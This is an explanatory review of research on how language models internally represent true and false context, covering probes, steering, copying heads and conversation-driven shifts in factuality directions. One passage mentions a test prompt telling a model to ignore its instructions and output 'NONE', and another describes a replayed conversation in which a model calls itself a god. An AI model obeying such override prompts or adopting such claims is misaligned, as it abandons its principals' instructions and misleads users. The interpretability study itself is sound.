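Nobody arranged the training text of ordinary pretrained models so that false statements would cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B an unfinished sentence about someone's language, preceded by other sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Because the comparison was between true and false context, some of that gap may come from true sentences raising the probability of the correct answer rather than false ones lowering it.

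They also tried to undo the effect by steering. They calculated the average difference between the layer 11 activations for true and false sentences, multiplied it by 3 and added it at every position. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the truth direction affects the output, but it does not isolate a falsity variable. The direction came from sentences that were themselves true or false, and adding it could make correct answers more likely without cancelling any record that earlier sentences were false.

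A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing the hypothesis. It uses checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Each prompt had four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify whether this context was true or false. They also measured how many of the facts the model could complete and how much more uncertain it was after false context than after true context (the difference in entropy).

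| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUC for the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The untrained model's score of 0.383 is well below chance, which suggests that these measurements are noisy, but the scores clearly rise during training. By the end, the activations contain linear information about whether the surrounding statements are true, and the model is less certain after false statements.

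The details don't match the one-layer model very well. Knowledge of facts and the probe's score rose together instead of in two distinct phases, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to a real model being trained on new facts throughout. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models represent the falsity of their context in a linearly readable way, but the mechanism remains unknown.

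### Truthful and untruthful kinds of author

The persona account, in which a model infers what kind of author wrote the text, relies on the same incentive. Joshi and colleagues assume that each source of text has its own beliefs and style, and that sources that tend to be truthful resemble one another. Ravfogel and colleagues describe truth co-occurrence as a simple way to quantify this idea.

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations predict the truthfulness of its answer before it gives one. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. A linear probe that read only the question's activations predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 of about 65%. The probe did better as the model processed more of the question, and performed at chance on the instructions that preceded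 every question. The model might infer what sort of text it is in from the question's wording or from a false assumption in it.

Further training gives stronger evidence that something general controls truthfulness. Before it, Alpaca answered 39% of the test questions truthfully. Training on truthful answers to factually unrelated questions raised this to 74%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions lowered it to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise.

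However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model could have improved by learning to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. After training on false answers, the score fell to 31%, a much clearer change. These results show that training can shift truthfulness across topics, but they are weaker evidence about what a prompt does.

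The economy argument requires errors to cluster across subjects, and Joshi and colleagues also ran an experiment on this condition. They trained small transformers on equations that each named an author. Every operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one set of training data, each author whom the model saw using every operator was either mostly right about all of them or mostly wrong about all of them. In another, each of these authors was right about a different selection of operators. The researchers then looked at how the model completed equations for new authors with an operator it had never seen them use.

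When the training data had consistent authors, the model gave correct answers for a new author who had been right so far and incorrect answers for one who had been wrong. Without consistent authors, there was no clear pattern, and the model even predicted wrong answers for the most truthful new author. In both cases, the model had seen the correct meaning of every operator. To develop a general variable for truthfulness, a model therefore seems to need training data in which the same sources are reliable, or unreliable, about many things. Real sources are somewhere in between, since a doctor can be right about medicine and wrong about law.

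A persona variable may depend on style, so rewriting a conspiracy theory as an encyclopedia entry should make a model treat it as more reliable. The four-token sequences have no style, so the model can detect falsehood in them only by comparing their claims with facts it has memorised.

The accounts also predict different wrong answers. An untruthful persona has particular beliefs, so a claim that the moon landing was a hoax should make a language model more likely to say that the Earth is flat than that it is a cube. In the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built, a false claim mostly lowers confidence, so this example fits the persona account better than it fits their model.

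*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives some reason to worry about superficial cues. Its prompts contain obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", but the claims it tests are common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that tracks how true a claim sounds will do badly on the test claims. During pretraining, models moved back and forth between tracking truth and tracking what sounds true, without steady progress. The test measures answers, not activations, but a probe trained on obvious cases, such as Pythia's false facts, could just as well have learned to detect how plausible the context sounds.

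### How strongly falsehoods cluster in real text

In the four-token data, a false claim guarantees that the next attribute is random. Real text is surely less regular. Suppose that 20% of all claims are false and that a model knows whether the previous claim was. With a large number of possible attributes, the gain depends on the strength of the clustering as follows:

| Chance that a claim is false after a false one | Gain per claim (bits) |
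|---|---|
| 20% (no clustering) | 0 |
| 40% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.72 |

Any clustering creates some incentive, but the incentive shrinks much faster than the clustering does. At 60%, halfway between no clustering and perfect clustering, the model gets about a fifth of the maximum gain.

For evidence from real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a dataset that Li, Peng and colleagues built in *MAVEN-FACT* (2024) to study whether events in a text actually took place. Annotators marked 71,274 events as either certain to have happened or certain not to have happened, and 2.09% were in the second group, "certain-false". Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.09% were both certain-false, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. So if one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another given event is too rises from about 2.1% to about 4.3%.

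With more than 70,000 events, this pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the clustering is weak. By the same calculation as in the table, knowing about one earlier event would reduce a model's loss on the next by at most 0.0003 bits. That is about one-fortieth of the smallest gain that produced a truth signal in the four-token experiments. The comparison is rough because a large model reads much more text and has much more to learn.

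A model that combined evidence from the whole article could do much better. If the rate of certain-false events varies between articles according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, knowing an article's exact rate would save about 0.014 bits per event. When clustering is weak, a model therefore has much more reason to keep a record of the whole text than to carry a signal from one claim to the next.

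The labels in *MAVEN-FACT* record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is true. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge each event from the text alone, and an event is certain-false if the text says it didn't happen. In the sentence "The final did not take place", the final is a certain-false event even if the sentence is true. An article that falsely reports events as having happened might contain no certain-false events.

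The data therefore show only that denials cluster. Falsehoods very plausibly cluster too, since conspiracy sites and encyclopedias differ so much in accuracy. But how strongly they cluster matters for the argument, and *MAVEN-FACT* does not estimate this. Fact-checking every claim in a sample of documents from a model's training data would provide an estimate.

### What training treats as false

Even if falsehoods do cluster, a model can only compare a claim with what it has learned from text. In the four-token data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. Training might therefore produce a variable that marks unusual claims, which would match falsity only where the truth appears more often in the text than any particular error.

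In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself favours correct answers. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then took the total probability that the model gave to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share of it. A model that only reproduced how often each solution appeared in training would score 50%.

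When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth. Consistent false rules did as well as correct ones in all but one of the set-ups. Frequency also mattered. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

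These results concern models' outputs on standalone problems, so they don't test truth co-occurrence directly. They do suggest that a model could represent a context as false only if the context looked irregular or unusual to it. Sums with random wrong answers would meet that condition, but a widespread misconception that many sources repeat in the same form might not.

Krestnikov's work also gives reason for caution about the argument from economy. He had expected models to disfavour false rules that take more information to store, and varied the number of constants in a rule from 1 to 64. The correct solution's share did not rise as constants were added, and he withdrew the claim. Training does not necessarily find a solution just because it would take less information to store. He did not examine whether models share variables between subjects, so his result does not show that they fail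 to do so.

### From one claim to the whole context

Neither the four-token sequences nor the Pythia prompts of Ravfogel and colleagues can separate a variable for the whole context from a signal about the latest claim. The Pythia prompts put several claims before the last one, but they all have the same truth value, so a probe that detected only whether the latest claim was false would score just as well.

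Nor does the one-layer mechanism extend naturally to long contexts. It works because a false claim leaves behind contributions that fail to cancel. If attention averages equally over all tokens, these leftovers become diluted as the text grows. After n false claims about different subjects, their combined squared length is proportional to

n / (2n + 1)²

which is 0.11 for one claim, 0.08 for two and 0.02 for ten. With the same coefficients, a longer run of falsehoods would produce a weaker signal. GPT-3.5's behaviour went the other way, with an error rate that was still rising after ten wrong answers.

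A deeper model could avoid the dilution by marking each false claim as it reads it and then combining the marks. Ravfogel and colleagues saw part of this in models with three layers. In four out of five training runs, the model registered the mismatch at the first attribute, and a later layer copied the result to the second subject. Copying one mark forward is much simpler than combining marks from many claims. Contexts that mix true and false claims would distinguish a signal about the latest claim from a variable for the whole context. After nine false sums followed by a correct one, only the variable for the whole context should still indicate falsity.

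## The view that copying and mismatch detection explain the behaviour

After reading "Deserts are wet" and "Apples are blue", a model might get the next question wrong simply because it continues the pattern in the text. On this view, some components of the model copy from earlier examples, others respond when a token differs from what the model predicted, and nothing represents the context as false. The evidence for copying is fairly direct, because researchers have found some of the components responsible and switched them off.

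Those components are attention heads. Each attention layer has several, which work in parallel and weight earlier tokens in different ways. Interpretability researchers had already described *induction heads*, which complete repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B and later reaches A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable, whether or not the sequence is true.

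### Where correct and incorrect examples diverge

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for heads of this kind that copy false labels. They gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 labelled examples from 14 text classification datasets, such as film reviews marked Positive or Negative. Each prompt had one version with correct labels and another in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, all the World news might be labelled Sports and all the Sports news labelled Business. The model then had to label a new text.

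With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after incorrect labels than after correct ones. The gap was 12 points when half the labels were wrong and 15 when the labels were random. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that fitted the pattern about twice as often with 40 examples as at the start. As in *Pigeonholing*, errors that concentrate on one wrong answer suggest copying.

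To find out where in the model this happens, Halawi and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which decodes a prediction from the middle of the computation. A model normally takes the vector after its last layer, h_L, normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix W that converts it into a score for every token:

scores = W · LayerNorm(h_L)

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the vector after an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would have produced if it had skipped the remaining layers. Unlike a linear probe, it has no weights fitted to the task, so it finds an answer only if the answer is already in the form that the output step uses.

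In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and incorrect labels. It then diverged sharply, at the same point within each model for almost every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Pythia-6.9B it came at layer 9. Halawi and colleagues call this the *critical layer*. Beyond it, accuracy kept improving after correct labels but declined after incorrect ones, which they call *overthinking*. With incorrect labels, the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped early.

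Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of the late layers by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives average accuracy after incorrect labels, in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Nothing removed | Late attention heads removed | Late feed-forward parts removed | Late layers removed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
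| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered as much accuracy as removing the entire late layers, and removing the feed-forward parts did almost nothing. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals made much difference. The evidence that the late heads reduce accuracy therefore comes mainly from GPT-J.

### The heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues picked out individual heads with a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A head that copies false labels should attend to the word "sport" after each of the three vegetables. To measure this, the researchers gave every head a score:

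score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

With three labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels after vegetables and a combined 20% on the labels after sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores 0. In the models Halawi and colleagues plotted, scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer.

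The researchers set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect labels across the 14 datasets, while accuracy after correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, as the theory requires. For random sets of heads, the average difference was −0.04.

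The heads were identified on a toy task about vegetables and sports, so their effect on film reviews and news topics is good evidence of a general copying mechanism. This explanation is incomplete, though, because about 61% of the gap remained. Other copying heads may account for some of the rest, and removing up to 75 heads improved results further on the toy task. Setting a head to zero can also disturb later layers, which would lower accuracy and hide part of the benefit.

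Overthinking also occurs when nothing in the prompt is false. Halawi and colleagues replaced Positive and Negative with the letters A and B, which have no correct meaning as labels for a film review, and accuracy still declined in the late layers. In a preliminary test, they saw a similar decline when a prompt told the model to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". Late heads that follow the context regardless of its content would explain both results.

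Halawi and colleagues instead argue that the truth of the labels matters, because the early layers did better than chance with the real labels but not with A and B. The truth of the labels does affect the early layers, which can't produce a sensible answer from meaningless labels, but that doesn't show that the late heads respond to falsehood.

### Copying a rule instead of a word

One objection is that a model can complete a sum wrongly even when the wrong answer appears nowhere in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, show that a model can copy a rule as well as a word. They gave six models lists of sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then an unfinished sum such as 3 + 3. In the main test, the answer that fit the rule had not appeared earlier in the list. All six models picked up the rule to some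 extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 followed it almost perfectly after eight examples.

Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma 2 9B. They propose that the early layers compute a provisional answer of 2 at the equals sign in "1 + 1 =". The next token is 3, and a group of heads at that position attends to the equals sign and detects the difference. At the last equals sign, the early layers compute a provisional answer of 6. A second group, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, attends to the earlier answers, retrieves the difference and adds "plus one" to the residual stream. Heads in the last two layers then appear to combine this with the provisional answer to give 7.

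Each function induction head supplies only part of the rule. For example, one head makes the number after the draft more probable, and another makes the draft less probable. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six such heads with outputs from a run on correct sums, the share of answers that were one too high fell from 86% to 0%, and the model completed every sum correctly. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

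Given false sums, this circuit does much of what a falsity variable would do. It detects that each answer differs from the right one, carries that information forward and produces another false answer. However, the information it carries is the size of the error, and the same heads are also active in tasks that involve no falsehood. They help the model shift letters two places along the alphabet, as in a simple cipher, and add in base 8, where 13 + 35 = 50 is true.

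The six heads also help the model answer exam questions when every answer in the prompt is shifted one letter later, so that B becomes C. In that task, a model could find the right answer and then shift it, which would give wrong answers even about facts that have not appeared in the prompt. Removing the six heads reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, so other components must contribute.

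If models copy rules, consistent errors should influence them more than random ones, whereas a falsity variable should be high after a list of either kind. The wrong answers in Huben's false sums were random, and GPT-4 mostly resisted them. The contrast favours copying, but only weakly, because GPT-4 had extensive training as an assistant and differs from the six models in many other ways. Giving a single model both kinds of list would be a much better test.

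### One bad example among seven good ones

The examples in these experiments were mostly or entirely wrong. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted only one example per prompt. In one of their tasks, four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families had to infer what an unknown operator meant. If the operator stood for addition, the correct examples would look like "4 ? 2 = 6", and the corrupted one might be "3 ? 5 = 15". In another task, the models had to learn invented words. Without examples, the models performed no better than chance on either task.

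The single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the corruption turned one of Qwen3-4B's right answers into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time.

A falsity variable can't easily explain this, because most of the context was correct and the model had no prior knowledge of the operator that an example could contradict. The model seems to have inferred a rule from the one bad example and applied it.

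Jiao and colleagues found traces of both rules inside the models. Linear probes could read the correct and the corrupted operator from the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a clear prediction only in the late layers. In the last layer they report, the corruption lowered the probability of the correct operator from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the probability of the corrupted operator from 0 to 0.22. *Overthinking the Truth* reports a similar pattern, in which the effect of bad examples on the answer also appears late.

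The responsible components are harder to identify in this task. Jiao and colleagues found early and middle heads that attend heavily to particular examples, and late heads that shift support away from the correct rule. Removing up to ten heads of either kind improved performance under corruption by at most 11% in relative terms, and by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B, so most of the damage has no known cause.

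### When a probe reads contradiction

Copying explains wrong answers but not why a linear probe can distinguish true contexts from false ones. The rival explanation for this is that the probe detects some mismatch other than falsity. For instance, a summary can conflict with the article it describes whether or not the article is true.

*A Single Direction of Truth* tested whether a model detects this kind of conflict. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each of two news datasets and had a version of GPT-4.1 write a new sentence for each summary, either sticking to the article or adding an invented detail. A separate "observer" model then processed the article and the summary, and a linear probe took its activation at the final full stop as input. Gemma 2 9B's F1 score of 0.98 comes from this test.

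The researchers also created 2,000 short stories to test for logical contradictions. In one, Jack has been bald for ten years, and the story ends with him going to the barber for either scalp oil or a haircut. On these stories, the 9B model scored 0.70 in its best layers and the 27B model scored 0.84.

A score of 0.70 is weaker than it sounds. If half of the endings are contradictory, as the paired design suggests, a classifier that labels every ending contradictory has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

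F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The paper's comparison with simpler methods is slightly more favourable to the probe, which scores 0.75 against 0.66 for a method that measures word overlap. But the big drop from news to stories suggests that the news probe relies partly on something easier to detect than contradiction, such as a name or number that isn't in the article. The paper warns that deliberately wrong sentences written by a model may contain recognisable patterns.

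Even a perfect probe for this task would not detect falsity:

| What the article contains | What the summary adds | Is the summary true? | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The tower is in Rome | no | yes |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The tower is in Paris | yes | no |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with no mention of its height | The tower's correct height | yes | no |

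The probe should flag both true summaries and pass the false one. In their blog post about the same experiments, *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) list gaps in world knowledge among the problems the probe does not solve. The probe transferred well between the two news datasets, but the paper does not show transfer from news to stories, let alone to false statements without a source.

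The steering test adds to the doubt about what the direction represents. The researchers scaled the probe direction from layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B and added it to the model's activations as the model began to write a summary. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each summary contained unsupported claims, and the researchers measured repetition separately.

| Strength of steering | Summaries with unsupported claims | Repetition rate |
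|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction affects what the model writes. But steering away from unsupported claims mostly made the model repeat itself, which leaves little room in a summary for new claims of any kind.

The researchers also ran a probe from the 9B model over a million passages of ordinary text. The lowest-scoring passages contained repeated text, such as a forum question that appeared twice word for word, and the highest-scoring passages had no obvious pattern. A direction that tracks whether text is new would explain these results at least as well as one that tracks whether text is supported.

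### Surprise as an alternative to falsity

Repeated text is easy to predict and most false statements are hard to predict, so a probe that appears to detect falsity might be detecting surprise. The surprise of a token is the model's error on it in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. Suppose a model gives 4 a probability of 98% after "1 + 3 =" and gives 7 a probability of 0.1%. The surprise is then 0.03 bits for 4 and about 10 bits for 7. If later tokens retain any trace of this difference, a linear probe could separate true sums from false ones perfectly without the model representing either as true or false. The probe could also work across subjects, because false statements about capitals and false medical advice are usually surprising too.

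*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* interprets its own results along these lines. It took 300 prompts, such as a question about which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States, and appended either the right answer (911) or a wrong one (999). After every layer, it used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two tokens:

κ = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong))

When the prompt ended in the wrong answer, κ fell as low as 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, where 0.5 means no preference. The paper suggests that the model retrieves the right answer, detects a discrepancy with the one in the prompt, and actively suppresses the right one. The paper calls this discrepancy a prediction error.

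The results may not justify that interpretation. When the prompt ended in the right answer, κ rose to between 0.77 and 0.90, almost a mirror image of the earlier result. In both cases, the model's internal state favoured the token it had just read, which it could do without representing which token was correct. This preference is not automatic, since Qwen2 1.5B stayed at 0.5 throughout.

The paper's control prompts suggest a similar problem. In LLaMA-2 13B, the activations for the two versions of a prompt still moved apart when neither token was factually right or wrong, to a cosine similarity of 0.59 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). On prompts that required specialist knowledge, the similarity was 0.49. Much of the separation therefore seems to come from reading two different tokens, and a smaller part seems to depend on facts.

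The paper's probes had average AUCs of 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the model, when they were trained on one field, such as transport, and tested on another, such as medicine. Within a single field, the average was about 1. Part of the signal is therefore shared between fields, but a signal of surprise would be too.

A signal based on current surprise should behave differently from a falsity variable in long false contexts, because wrong answers should become less surprising as a model learns to predict them. Suppose that after ten wrong answers the model gives the wrong option a probability of 70%, in line with GPT-3.5's error rate in Huben's experiment. Another wrong answer then carries only 0.5 bits of surprise, and a right answer carries 1.7. The surprise signal would fade as the falsehoods accumulated and then reverse, while a falsity variable should stay high. A running total of past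 surprise would be harder to distinguish from falsity, so an experiment would also need true contexts that are just as surprising.

### What copying leaves unexplained

If a model reads false sums and then gives a wrong answer to an open question about geography, copying doesn't explain the error, because no earlier answer fits the question and no arithmetic rule applies to it. Defenders of a falsity variable can point to such errors, but there is little evidence that they are common. The conversation about chakras lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on general facts by only four points.

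Huben's results on everyday questions are harder to judge. If GPT-3.5 learned to choose the less closely associated word, heads like those Ye and colleagues found might be able to implement that rule. But simple copying does not easily explain Huben's faulty first run, which contained the same kind of wrong answers under a different speaker label and produced few errors.

A falsity variable could also work through the copying heads by switching them on. Suppose a question has two options, and write the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers as

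margin = r − g·c

The probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), where margin = r − g × c. Here r is the support for the right answer from the model's own knowledge, c is the support for the wrong answer from earlier examples, and g is how strongly the attention heads copy. With r = 3 and c = 2, the probability is 73% when g = 1 and 27% when g = 2. If copying is the whole explanation, g is the same whether the context is true or false, whereas if a falsity variable controls the heads, g rises when the context is false.

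Under both accounts, removing the heads removes the term g·c and raises the probability of the right answer to 95%, so the ablations in *Overthinking the Truth* can't distinguish between the two accounts. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the heads sit in late layers because they attend to complex features such as whether an example is correct. But the score they used to choose the heads measures attention to examples of the same class, and they computed it only on prompts with incorrect labels. Measuring the same heads' attention on prompts with correct labels would be a simple check. If the attention is just as strong, a falsity variable probably isn't controlling it.

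The formula also shows a limit to the argument from new subjects. When there is nothing to copy, c is 0 and g makes no difference. A falsity variable that acted only through copying heads would then cause no errors on new subjects, so the absence of such errors would not rule it out. To cause them, the variable would also have to lower r by weakening the model's use of its own knowledge. Copying would be a poor explanation if false sums led to wrong answers about geography and correct sums in the same format did not.

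Pythia-6.9B would be a good model in which to look for a falsity variable that controls the copying heads, because its critical layer is known and Ravfogel and colleagues have already read the truth of its context with a linear probe. Such a variable has to be present before those heads act. If a probe can read it by about layer 9, and steering along its direction changes how strongly the heads copy while the text stays the same, that would be evidence for the variable. If the signal appears only after the copying heads and disappears when researchers remove them, the probe was probably reading what the heads had copied.

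## The view that context changes what a model represents as true

If a prompt states that a café closes on Mondays, a model that then reads "The café is open on Monday" should represent that statement as false, even though nothing in its training data settles the question. Models have to take in facts this way to be useful with documents, and they would process false text the same way. After "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" would move towards true, and its representation of "The Eiffel Tower is in France" would move towards false.

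If false text changes which statements a model's activations represent as true, the model can answer wrongly without a falsity variable or copying heads, since its answers follow those activations. This is close to the opposite of the hypothesis, because the model accepts the false context instead of marking it as false. A falsity variable should affect statements on every subject, whereas accepting a false claim should affect only the statements it bears on, and should move some of them towards true.

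### From one statement to the next

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked for this process using short prompts that gave one or more premises and then a conclusion. For example, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and the conclusion might name the month with the shortest days. The researchers then used linear probes to measure how strongly Llama 2 7B internally represented the conclusion as true.

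The most accurate probe, which was trained on prompts with premises, gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.92 with supporting premises and 0.10 with contradicting premises. The probabilities from a probe trained without premises moved in the same directions but less far, averaging 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting ones.

The researchers also changed the prompts to call the supporting premises incorrect. Most of these premises were school science facts, so the prompts were usually wrong about them. The average for the conclusions fell from 0.92 to 0.60. It would have stayed at 0.92 if the model had relied on what it had already learned about the premises, and dropped to 0.50 or below if the model had relied on the prompt. The result is much closer to what relying on the prompt would produce. In another model, OLMo 7B, training to follow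 instructions made the later layers rely more on the prompt.

Text with no bearing on whether a conclusion was true still changed the probes' outputs for that conclusion. An unrelated premise changed the best probe's output 58% as much as the real premise did, and a string of random characters changed it 52% as much. For the probe trained without premises, the figures were 90% and 104%. Much of any shift after false text may therefore have nothing to do with what the text claims.

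The best evidence that later truth values depend on earlier ones comes from an intervention in Llama 2 13B. Without changing the text, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of the premises along the probe's direction, from true towards false. The model then represented conclusions that followed from the premises as less true, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that contradicted the premises as more true. If a variable only marked the whole context as false, both kinds of conclusion should have shifted the same way. The model evidently uses the content of the premises, although other processes may also contribute, since the effect was at most about ten points.

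### Conversations that reverse the factuality direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied much longer contexts in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right half the time, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question once with each answer. They recorded the activation at the "yes" or "no" and fitted a logistic regression to these activations to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Because the answer was already in the text, they could see how the model represented answers it wouldn't have given itself.

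The researchers' first direction reversed under the opposite-day prompt, which asked for reversed answers and then gave two examples. After the request alone, the direction already separated factual from non-factual answers much less well. After the examples, the non-factual answers scored as more factual. The researchers suspected that the direction tracked whichever answer the situation called for, so they fitted a new one on data that included opposite-day prompts, with the answers still labelled according to the facts.

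They summarised the results with a margin, which adds up over all questions the difference

φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

where φ is the score along the direction. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, the question contributes 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5, and the direction now ranks the wrong answer as the more factual.

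Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin for questions about its topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own accuracy, in per cent, followed a similar pattern:

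| Questions about | Empty context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 |

Opposite day affected every subject, as a falsity variable would, but the instruction covered every subject. The conversation about consciousness mostly affected its own subject, as the context-shift account predicts. The "factual" answers about consciousness are debatable, which is partly why the researchers added the chakras conversation, where the truth is less in doubt.

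The evidence that general facts were unaffected is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer to analyse partly by how well the direction classified general questions after the target conversation. This favours layers where those questions were still classified correctly. However, the researchers also checked other layers, and the ordering of the conditions was the same in every layer after factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model.

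The margin also would not reveal a falsity variable that made every answer look less factual by the same amount. If a conversation lowered both scores in the example by 3, from 2 and −1 to −1 and −4, the margin would still be 3. The paper's separate plots for the two kinds of answer show some shift towards non-factual for all answers after the consciousness conversation, as such a variable would produce, although the reversal on the topic questions is still clear.

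### Speakers, stories and corrections

Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, in case replaying words it hadn't written had affected the results. They kept the user's side as close to the original as they could, and Gemma's representations changed in much the same way.

In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. If the model had come to represent whatever was in its context as true, the accumulated text should have affected the scores more than whose turn it was. The swings look more like the speaker effect in Huben's experiments.

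Fiction changed the scores far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun barely changed the scores for questions about it, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect. This counts against the idea that a model represents whatever it reads as true. To treat a claim in a story differently from one in a conversation, the model has to represent some difference between the two kinds of passage. It could do this with a variable for the whole context, but that variable might mark fiction or the identity of the speaker instead of falsity.

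Lampinen and colleagues added a correction to the chakras conversation, in which the user asked for a review of anything problematic and the model criticised its earlier replies. The scores for the topic questions moved back substantially, but they were still not right more often than wrong. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising itself makes the model less confident. A falsity variable would also explain the smaller margin on unrelated subjects, but this is a single observation.

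The change was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B, from a different family, also reversed on opposite day. The researchers could not run the conversations on it because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, too few for a reliable baseline.

All of these measurements come after the answer, so they can't show that the representations caused it. To test causation, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction made "yes" more likely on chakra questions in an empty context, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation. The same vector can have opposite effects in different contexts, which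 is a practical problem for using steering to correct a model.

### How far context turns a truth vector

A reversal is an extreme case. Context could also turn the direction that separates true from false by a smaller angle, or move the two sides further apart. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured both effects in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They asked four models either to support or to refute a statement, with and without a passage of context, and recorded the activation just before the reply. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counts as a true reply, and the opposite counts as a false one. The *truth vector* for a statement is

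v = (activation before the true reply) − (activation before the false reply)

Call it v₀ without context and v₁ with context. The angle θ between them and their relative length r are given by

cos θ = (v₀ · v₁) / (|v₀| |v₁|)

r = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

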